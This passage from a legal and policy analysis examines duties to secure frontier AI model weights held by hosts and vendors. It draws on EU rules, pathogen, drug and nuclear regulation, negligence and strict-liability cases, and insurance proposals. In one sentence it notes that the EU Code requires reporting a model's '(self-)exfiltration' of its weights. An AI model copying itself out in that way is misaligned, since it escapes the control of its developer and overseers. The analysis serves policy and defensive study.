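A signatory to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose. It must also tell the Commission's AI Office how far its protections match recognised guidance, and the code gives RAND's report on weights as an example of such guidance. RAND's security levels therefore have an indirect role in EU regulation, although no signatory has to reach a particular level.

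The Code defines insider threats by access to "sensitive organisational resources". Its examples are mostly the developer's own people, such as senior managers and disgruntled employees, but the definition doesn't depend on who employs the person. A technician employed by the host therefore seems to be an insider whom the developer must plan for.

The Code also handles reporting better than the American statutes do. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", even if nobody was hurt. The Code refers to breaches that the model's "involvement" led to, which fits a model that copies itself out better than one that a technician steals. But a developer that did not report an ordinary theft on that basis would be taking a considerable risk.

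The Code's security commitment does not cover every closed model. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so a developer's duty can end when a competitor releases the weights of a more capable model. The duty also ends once the model's own weights are publicly available for download. The Code does not specify who must have made them available, so the vendor's employee could arguably end the developer's duty by posting the files.

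Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be a trivial expense for the same company.

### Securing machines that someone else owns

Article 55 makes the developer responsible for infrastructure that it often rents. If a host leaves a server room unlocked, the Commission can fine the developer, but not the host, under this Act. Article 101 gives the developer some protection by allowing fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. A developer that chose a good host and checked its work may not have been negligent.

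How much a developer can check depends on the site. If it rents a whole data centre, it may be able to negotiate for its own cameras, guards or inspectors. It has little hope of inspecting a building that a large cloud company shares among thousands of customers, so there it would normally rely on an outside auditor's report. The auditor usually tests whether the host follows its own list of controls, not whether those controls would stop someone from stealing a frontier model.

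The Code calls for regular inspections but doesn't specify who should carry them out. A developer could presumably let the host inspect its own site and require it to hand over the records, but this would do little to protect the weights from the host's management. The register of copies has a similar weakness, because the developer relies on the host to report backups, replaced disks and files moved between sites. Encryption reduces the risk from unlisted copies, but not from the machines that decrypt the weights.

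A developer that rents machines therefore seems to be responsible mainly for choosing a host carefully, getting the right promises from that host and checking as much as possible. If a host offers a small developer only inadequate standard terms, the developer must go elsewhere to comply.

EU law deals with this problem more directly in other fields. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that rents cloud services for its critical functions must have a contract that lets the bank and its regulator inspect the host. EU authorities also supervise the most important hosts directly. Data protection law puts a security duty on both the company that controls personal data and any company that processes the data for it. Article 55 doesn't provide for inspection or supervision of companies that host model weights, or give those companies a security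 duty. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included third-party audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Rules that bind hosts directly

The main EU security law for hosts is *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2. Member states had to apply it from October 2024, though many were late. It requires cloud companies and data-centre operators, apart from most small ones, to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage the risks to their systems. Recital 35 explains that it also covers data centres that do not offer cloud services, so it can bind a firm that only rents out secure space for other companies' servers. For large hosts, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

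A theft of weights can be a reportable incident under these rules even if nobody is hurt. For a cloud company, significant incidents include suspected malicious acts that compromise the confidentiality of stored data (Mayer Brown, 2024), and what the technician did fits that description. The host would have to send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

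The developer might not hear that its weights were copied from a host. NIS2 requires hosts to tell customers, where appropriate, about incidents that are likely to affect the service they receive. Copying a file doesn't interrupt the service, so a host could argue that it only has to tell the authorities. The developer would then depend on its contract for notice.

NIS2 is mainly meant to keep essential services running and to protect the systems behind them. It is not aimed at the theft of weights and never mentions AI models. Its measures should be proportionate to the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their social and economic effects, so a regulator could reasonably expect more from a host with a frontier model than from one that stores personal photographs. However, the regulator would first have to know that the host had such a model, and neither NIS2 nor the AI Act requires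 the developer to tell the host what it is storing.

If a host's own management orders it to copy a customer's files, NIS2 also adds no reason to refuse beyond the ordinary law against such copying. It is unlikely to apply to an American data centre that serves only an American developer, even if the resulting model is sold in Europe. American federal law appears to impose no comparable security duty on cloud hosts in general, though those that serve government agencies must meet standards such as FedRAMP. Britain's network security regulations of 2018 cover cloud services, but the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary.

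### Pathogens

American law gives security duties for some dangerous materials to whoever holds them. Its rules on pathogens began as controls on transfers, much like export rules. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and Congress responded the next year with a law on shipments of listed pathogens. Laboratories that held these pathogens but did not ship them did not have to register. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession.

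An organisation that possesses, uses or transfers a listed pathogen must now register with the federal government, unless an exemption applies. It must appoint a responsible official, follow a written security plan and report any theft or loss immediately. It can send the pathogen only to another approved holder, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. The regulations define access as having possession or "the ability to gain possession". By that definition, the technician would have had access as soon as he received a login that opened the files, even though he had no permission to open them.

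A similar law for weights would require hosts, vendors and customers with their own copies to register, so the government would know where the copies were. It could also define possession for its own purposes, so the courts would not first have to decide whether a person can possess a file. Under one of the existing exemptions, a diagnostic laboratory that unexpectedly finds a listed pathogen in a patient's sample can avoid registration if it secures the sample, reports it and transfers or destroys it within seven days. A similar exemption might reasonably cover a website that finds leaked weights among its users' uploads.

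Pathogens, like weights, may be stolen without any sign in the original stock, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. But a laboratory keeps its stocks in a few rooms, while a popular model may be in the memory of thousands of machines. If "ability to gain possession" covered everyone who could access one of those machines, the FBI might have to vet much of a cloud company's staff. Officials can also list anthrax by name, whereas they would have to test each new model to decide whether it was dangerous enough to control.

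### Controlled drugs

The Controlled Substances Act is closer to the current AI statutes. Companies that make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs must register and guard against theft, but carriers and warehouses are exempt if they hold the drugs in the usual course of business. The registered company must choose a carrier or warehouse with adequate security, and the supplier must report losses in transit. A developer is in much the same position under Article 55, except that Article 55 does not expressly require it to choose a host with adequate security.

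They also show how a regulator can define adequate security by the effort an attacker needs. A safe for the most strictly controlled drugs must withstand 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry, 10 man-minutes of forced entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation. RAND's levels describe attackers in a similar way, but nobody has yet turned them into a test that an inspector could apply to a server room.

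The exemption for carriers makes sense because a carrier has no need to open the box. The same exemption would suit a host that only stores encrypted weights and has no key. A cloud partner that decrypts the model and sells its outputs is more like a pharmacy, which has to register. The regulations also advise companies not to label packages as containing controlled drugs. That precaution is harder to justify for weights, because a host that doesn't know it is storing them may give them only ordinary protection.

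### Nuclear material

In 1954 Congress let licensed companies hold enriched uranium and plutonium for civilian use, but the government kept ownership. Companies leased the material and had to pay for any they lost. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, relied heavily on this liability to make them careful. In 1965 an inventory at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, failed to account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The company paid for it, but nobody fully established where it had gone. The commission later added detailed rules on guards, barriers and accounting.

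By then Congress had ended compulsory government ownership, in 1964, and let private companies own the material. They still needed a licence to hold it. Under the current rules, anyone may own such material without applying for permission, but only a company with a specific licence may possess it, and that company must report a theft within an hour of discovering it. This is almost the reverse of the AI statutes, under which the developer has the duty to secure the weights and the company that physically holds them usually has none. (The separate rules on who pays after a nuclear accident concern liability to outsiders.)

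The nuclear example suggests that a legislature can regulate the holders of weights without first settling who owns them, and that changing the owner would not by itself make the weights safer. It also casts some doubt on the idea that a developer's financial interest, or a host's fear of a large bill, is enough protection. But nuclear regulators can compare the uranium that enters a plant with what leaves and what remains, and investigate any difference. A regulator of weights could not rely on a similar check, because someone can steal a copy of a model while every authorised copy stays in place.

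## Liability to outsiders when stolen weights cause harm

Suppose criminals buy the technician's copy of the weights and use the model to shut down a power network for a week, and people die in hospitals and unheated homes. Their families have no contract with the developer or its host, and the AI safety statutes leave enforcement to officials. The families can sue the criminals, if they can be found. To recover from a company that lost control of the weights, they would have to rely mainly on negligence, the general law on carelessness that injures others.

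### Liability for someone else's crime

English and American courts start from the rule that nobody has to protect a stranger from a third person's wrongdoing. A shopkeeper who sees a burglar climbing into the house opposite need not call the police. The main exceptions apply to people who control the wrongdoer or create the danger the wrongdoer exploits.

In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers from a borstal, a reformatory for young offenders, took some boys to camp on an island. The owner of a damaged yacht alleged that the officers had gone to bed, leaving seven boys free to take another yacht and run it into the owner's. D'Isa, in *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht Co., Ltd*, explains that earlier cases recognised a duty where the defendant could control both the wrongdoer and the victim. The House of Lords went further and held that the Home Office could owe a duty to the yacht's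 owner. Lord Diplock limited this duty to people whose property the boys were likely to steal or damage while escaping.

A host has this kind of control over its own technician at work, but not over an outside hacker or a criminal who buys the weights later. If one of those people causes harm, victims suing the host would have to argue that it created a danger. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), Lord Goff thought that a villager who stores fireworks in an unlocked shed might well be liable if boys set them off and burn down the house next door.

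English courts apply this exception narrowly. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked for hours with the key in the ignition. Somebody stole it and killed a cyclist, but the Court of Appeal held the company not liable.

An American court, the D.C. Circuit, had reached the opposite result fifty years earlier in *Ross v. Hartman* (1943). A driver left a truck in a public alley with the key in the switch so that a garage attendant could take it inside for the night. Within two hours someone drove it away and ran over Ross. A city ordinance required drivers to lock unattended vehicles, and the judges read it as a safety rule for people in the street, so breaking it was negligence. The thief's crime did not excuse the truck's owner, because the driver was negligent for creating the risk of such a crime.

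An outsider might try the same argument against a developer that ignored the security plan it had published under California's SB 53. The argument would be harder to make than in *Ross*, because the developer writes its own plan. An outsider suing an American host usually has no comparable statute to cite.

Many courts outside Washington refused to follow *Ross*, and in *R. W. Claxton, Inc. v. Schaff* (1948) a dissenting judge of the same court that decided it called it "unsound and erroneous". Even in Washington, the court limited it in *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company* (1955), holding that a stolen truck's crash fifteen miles south of Petersburg, Virginia, many hours after the theft, was too remote from the owner's carelessness. That limit makes some sense for trucks, because a thief is probably most dangerous during the getaway. But stolen weights do not become safer with distance,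 though they may become safer over time as defences improve.

In *Roberts v. Lane* (1955), the court refused to find a car owner negligent as a matter of law for losing a set of keys and not changing the lock. The decision is little reassurance for a developer that loses the key to its encrypted weights, because replacing a digital key is routine and the possible harm is far greater. California's courts look for special circumstances in such cases. In 1964 they found such circumstances where workers had left a two-ton truck overnight in a rough neighbourhood with the keys inside.

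### The anthrax case

The closest precedent for weights is probably the Florida Supreme Court's *United States of America v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens worked for a publisher in Boca Raton and died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax that someone had mailed to the company. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from one of their laboratories. She claimed that samples had been missing from the army's laboratory since at least 1992, and that Battelle had failed to check staff backgrounds.

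The government replied that it owed nothing to a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal. The court disagreed, relying partly on section 302B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which recognises that an act may be negligent because it gives someone else an opportunity for crime. A comment on the section says a person must guard against this when their own act has exposed the victim to "a recognizable high degree of risk", or when they have a special responsibility to the victim. The judges thought the first situation applied, because the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax, and handling it without adequate security created a new danger. They did not accept that the laboratories had merely failed to act.

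The decision established only that the claim could proceed. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting fault. By then the FBI had concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army laboratory, who had died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the threat came from an insider, as in the technician's case.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), relies on *Stevens* to argue that American negligence law already covers badly secured weights. The article's examples include a developer that stores a model carelessly, so that an insider steals it and kills many people, one that fails to protect a copy on its way to a government tester, and one that gives a copy to a testing firm without discovering that a malicious insider has compromised it. Product liability would cover none of these cases, because it requires a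 sale or commercial distribution. Courts sometimes exempt defendants from the duty of care for policy reasons, but Ramakrishnan finds that they often refuse when someone steals a dangerous thing and the harm is severe and highly foreseeable.

Ramakrishnan writes about developers, but the reasoning should extend to some hosts, since the duty in *Stevens* came from handling the anthrax, not from owning it. The main doubt is whether a judge would see model weights, which are only data, as comparable to anthrax.

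### What else the victims would have to prove

Foreseeability should be fairly easy to prove against a frontier developer, because developers publish documents about how criminals could misuse their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would lack developers' legal, commercial and reputational reasons to use the models safely. A host could more plausibly say it did not foresee the danger, especially if the developer never told it what the files were.

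Outsiders would also face the usual bar on negligence claims for purely financial loss. If someone used the stolen model to cause a blackout, a factory could claim for machines ruined by the blackout, but a shop that only lost a week's sales usually could not. Someone who used the model to empty bank accounts might therefore cause enormous losses that no custodian had to pay for.

Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The victims would have to show that the criminals used the stolen model, that it contributed to the harm, and that the defendant's specific carelessness let them get it. The judges in *Ross* gave the example of a meddler who releases the truck's brake without touching the ignition. If the truck rolls downhill and hurts someone, leaving the key in the switch did not cause the injury. Likewise, a host that neglected its cameras is not liable for that neglect if the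 thief copied the weights over the network from another country.

If the criminals might have used either the technician's copy or the vendor's, American victims could cite *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction, and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The injured man could not prove whose shot it was, so the California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless that hunter could show that the shot was not his. A court might treat the host and the vendor the same way if both were careless. But once the vendor's employee has put the weights online, the host can argue that the criminals would have had the model anyway.

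Ramakrishnan is fairly optimistic about such problems, because American judges often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. English courts are stricter outside a few special fields, such as asbestos disease.

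### The keeper of a dangerous thing

An older English rule imposes liability without proof of carelessness. In 1860, water from a new mill reservoir broke through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner, Rylands, had hired competent contractors and did not know about the shafts. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, Mr Justice Blackburn still held him liable, reasoning that someone who collects a dangerous thing on his land for his own purposes "must keep it in at his peril", subject to excuses such as an act of God. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, and Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural".

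This rule would suit people harmed by stolen weights because it binds the person who keeps the thing, whoever owns it. A host brings the weights onto its land and does so for profit. Later courts have narrowed the rule in ways that would almost certainly defeat the claim, however:

- The thing must escape from the land. In 1946 the House of Lords rejected a claim by an inspector whom an exploding shell had injured inside a munitions factory, since nothing had left the premises. A copied file does leave, but only because someone takes it.
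- The rule protects interests in land. When the House of Lords (2003) reviewed it in *Transco v Stockport*, the judges kept it for exceptional dangers but would not extend it to death or personal injury.
- A stranger's deliberate act is a defence. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a basin and left the tap running, and the Privy Council held that the building's occupier was not liable for the flood. A hacker would be a stranger in this sense, though perhaps the host's own technician would not.

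Australia's highest court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994. Oxford University Press says in a teaching podcast that some people think the rule has little practical significance, because negligence, nuisance and environmental statutes now cover many of the cases it once did. An English court is unlikely to revive it for computer files.

American courts developed *Rylands* into strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, and at least one applied it to harm that followed a theft. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storehouse near Anchorage to hide what they had taken. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the storehouse strictly liable for damage to nearby buildings. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for applying this kind of liability to advanced AI. But unlike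 stored explosives, weights on a disk hurt nobody until someone runs them, so a court that applied strict liability to training or releasing a model might still hesitate to apply it to storage.

### Whether the duty should follow physical control

*Stevens*, *Yukon* and *Rylands* all put liability on whoever kept the dangerous thing. As applied to weights, the argument for doing the same has four premises:

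1. A thief who gets a frontier model's weights could use them to do grave harm to strangers.
2. Whoever physically controls a copy can do the most to stop someone from stealing it.
3. That person has chosen to hold the copy, and knows or should know what it is.
4. Someone who chooses to hold a dangerous thing, and can guard it at reasonable cost, owes reasonable care to the people it endangers.

If these are true, a host or vendor owes outsiders a duty of care whatever its contract with the developer says.

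Whether the first premise holds depends on the model. If anyone can legally download an equally capable rival, stealing a closed model adds little danger. The premise is most plausible for a model well ahead of the downloadable ones, or one with dangerous skills that its developer has withheld.

Encryption weakens the second premise because it divides control between the host and the key-holder. It seems fairest to make each company answerable for the part it controls, as with the duties owed to the developer. A developer whose key policy let someone with a maintenance login decrypt the files would then owe outsiders a duty of care in setting that policy.

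Two companies can both be negligent towards the same victim. A host might also object that the developer made the dangerous weights, decided how many copies to create and chose where to put them. That is a good reason for the developer to owe a duty, but it does not relieve the host of its own. A company that carefully chooses a competent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness, but American courts make an exception for inherently dangerous work. Victims would ask the courts to apply that exception to the storage of frontier weights.

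The third premise is the weakest, because a host may not know what its customers' files contain. In 1866, workers at the San Francisco office of the carrier Wells Fargo tried to open a leaking crate with a mallet and chisel. It contained nitroglycerine, which exploded, killing several people and wrecking the building. The US Supreme Court held in 1872 that the carrier had not been negligent, because it neither knew nor had reason to suspect what was in the crate. A host that stores an unlabelled file for an ordinary fee could rely on that case, but one that leases a whole data centre to a frontier developer could not, because it knows roughly what its customer does there.

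The control argument therefore works best against a vendor with a readable copy, a cloud partner that runs the model, or a large host that knows its customer. It is weak against a company that stores encrypted files for thousands of people. A developer could strengthen the argument by telling its host in writing that it is storing model weights, though more people would then know where the weights are.

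### How much care is worth paying for

Even if the host owes a duty, it only has to take reasonable care. American lawyers often explain this standard with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner had to take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L), or B < P × L.

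Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone will steal a model's weights from a host. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and outsiders $10 billion. The host could eliminate the risk with a safeguard that costs $40 million a year.

| Whose loss counts | Loss from a theft | Expected loss per year | Is the safeguard worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $2 billion | $20 million | No |
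| Outsiders' | $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| Everyone's | $12 billion | $120 million | Yes |

If neither company has to compensate outsiders, the developer will offer its host at most $20 million a year for the safeguard, and the host will refuse. Both companies are acting sensibly, but society is $80 million a year worse off. Negotiating a better contract would not help, because the people with the most to lose are not parties to it.

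If the law makes either the host or the developer pay for outsiders' losses, the two companies will probably buy the safeguard. A liable host would install it and raise its price, while a liable developer would pay the host to install it. Which company is liable matters less than whether their combined expected payments are large enough to justify the safeguard. The developer's own risk justifies $20 million of the annual cost, so the companies need to expect at least another $20 million a year in payments to outsiders, or $2 billion per theft.

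They could easily expect less. A liable company with only $1 billion cannot pay more than that. If outsiders have only a 15% chance of proving their case, the expected payments are $15 million a year, and the safeguard still looks $5 million too expensive. The result is the same if 85% of the outsiders' losses are of a kind negligence law doesn't cover.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability of a theft. With these figures, the safeguard is worth its cost to society if it lowers the yearly risk by more than about 0.33 percentage points. If it lowered the risk only from 1% to 0.7%, it would prevent $36 million of expected losses, which is less than the safeguard costs, so Hand's test would not require it.

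Courts rarely do this arithmetic. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute whether negligence is really a comparison of this sort. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that in practice courts tend to ask whether the defendant followed its industry's best practices. If no host buys the safeguard, a jury may conclude that a reasonable host would not buy it. Hand rejected that reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs without working radios had missed a storm warning. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

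### Four ways to allocate the liability

Legislators could choose who pays outsiders instead of leaving it to judges. The table shows what each choice would do in the example.

| Who is liable | How the safeguard might get bought | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The developer pays the host to install it | The developer may be unable to check the host's work |
| The custodian alone | The host installs it and charges the developer | The developer has less reason to limit the number of copies |
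| Both jointly | Either company pays, or they share the cost | The richer company may pay for the other's carelessness |
| One insured party, as in nuclear law | The insurer makes it a condition of cover | Everyone else escapes liability, and a cap may leave victims short |

**The developer alone.** The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislators, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause, such as 100 deaths, more than $1 billion of property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The blackout would qualify. The bill makes no exception for stolen models. A developer that releases its weights is liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm within five years, but no such limit applies when weights are stolen.

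The bill exempts cloud hosts from liability under the Act unless they direct or materially shape the model's development or release. They would remain liable under other laws, so the families could still sue a careless host for negligence. The bill also voids any contract that requires anyone except a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. If an ordinary host left the weights on an open server, the developer would have to pay the victims and could not enforce a promise by the host to reimburse it. The developer could apparently enforce that promise if the host were also a frontier developer, as Google is.

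In a one-page summary, Future of Life Institute (2026) explains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. That concern is reasonable for a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, but it is a much less convincing reason to protect the world's largest cloud companies from being held to a promise they made about their own data centres.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for developers generally. One reason is that a model can bring large benefits to people who never pay for it, so a developer that must pay for all the harm may hold back useful models. Another is that strict liability can give a company that could not pay for a catastrophe too little reason to buy safeguards. Suppose such a developer has $5 billion, and a $40 million safeguard would halve the 1% risk. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces its expected payments by only $25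 million a year, less than the safeguard's price, because the developer must still pay if a theft happens. Under negligence, the safeguard saves it the full $50 million, because a developer that has taken proper care owes nothing.

**The custodian alone.** No prominent AI proposal of 2025 or 2026 appears to place all the liability on whoever held the leaked copy. This is understandable, since most proposals mainly address malfunctions and customer misuse, over which the host has little influence. The idea has more merit for thefts because it gives the custodian a direct reason to protect the weights well. But a developer with no liability might choose the cheapest host, and a small vendor could go bankrupt before paying victims in full.

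**Joint liability.** Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any liable company, which must then recover the others' shares from them. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), another model bill, would allow this across the AI value chain. The bill treats frontier models as products, so a host sued over a theft could reply that nobody had sold or distributed anything. Outside product liability, holding a negligent developer and a negligent host jointly liable would suit most thefts, since each controls part of the security. Large hosts would presumably then demand more control over their customers' keys and logins.

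*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes sharing liability among rival developers instead. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to contribute. This is meant to give each developer a reason to monitor the others. A developer would then care whether a competitor's host kept the weights secure, but it could find out only if the competitor shared details of its security, and sharing them might help a thief.

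Nuclear law channels claims to the plant's operator, even if a supplier was at fault. Under international conventions and Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the operator is generally the only company that victims can sue, it is liable without fault, and it must carry insurance. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 achieves much the same by making the operator's insurance cover anyone who is liable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Act combined private insurance with government support because private companies had been reluctant to invest in nuclear power. Today American operators buy private insurance for each plant, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a second layer. The two layers total about $16 billion per accident, which is also the limit of the operators' liability unless Congress acts.

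Under the 1963 Vienna Convention, an operator can remain liable for damage done with stolen nuclear material for up to twenty years after the theft.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI, in which the developer's liability for catastrophes would be strict, exclusive and capped. Exclusive liability reduces litigation and saves insurers from covering several companies for the same disaster. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also uses nuclear liability as a model for frontier AI.

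Nuclear law channels liability to the company that runs the site and protects the company that designed the reactor. Trout would instead channel liability to the AI developer, which is more like the designer, because developers can usually prevent AI accidents at the lowest cost. That is probably right when a model malfunctions. But when weights are stolen from a data centre, the host is the closer equivalent of the nuclear operator, and making the developer exclusively liable would prevent outsiders from suing a host whose lax security allowed the theft.

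### Insurance

Channelling works only if the liable party can pay, so its supporters usually want compulsory insurance. Existing policies would not be enough. Trout (2025) finds that they almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and war-like acts. The infrastructure exclusion would probably apply to the blackout, and an insurer might invoke the war exclusion if a foreign state had stolen the weights. Commercial cover also seems to be limited to about $20 billion per company.

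Insurers told Trout that they might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, but its expected payout in the worked example is only $3 million. Insurers would charge that much more because they know little about these risks, so few developers would buy such a policy voluntarily.

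Trout therefore recommends requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The proposal would bar them from using an insurance subsidiary that covers only its own parent, because such a subsidiary would do little to make the parent more careful. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, so the developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

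An insurer with $2 billion at stake has good reason to inspect. American Nuclear Insurers regularly sends its engineers to inspect plants and sets each plant's premium partly on what they find. An AI insurer could do the same for data centres and offer a discount for the $40 million safeguard. But an insurer that covers only developers has no automatic right to enter a host's building, so each developer would have to negotiate access for the insurer in its hosting contract.
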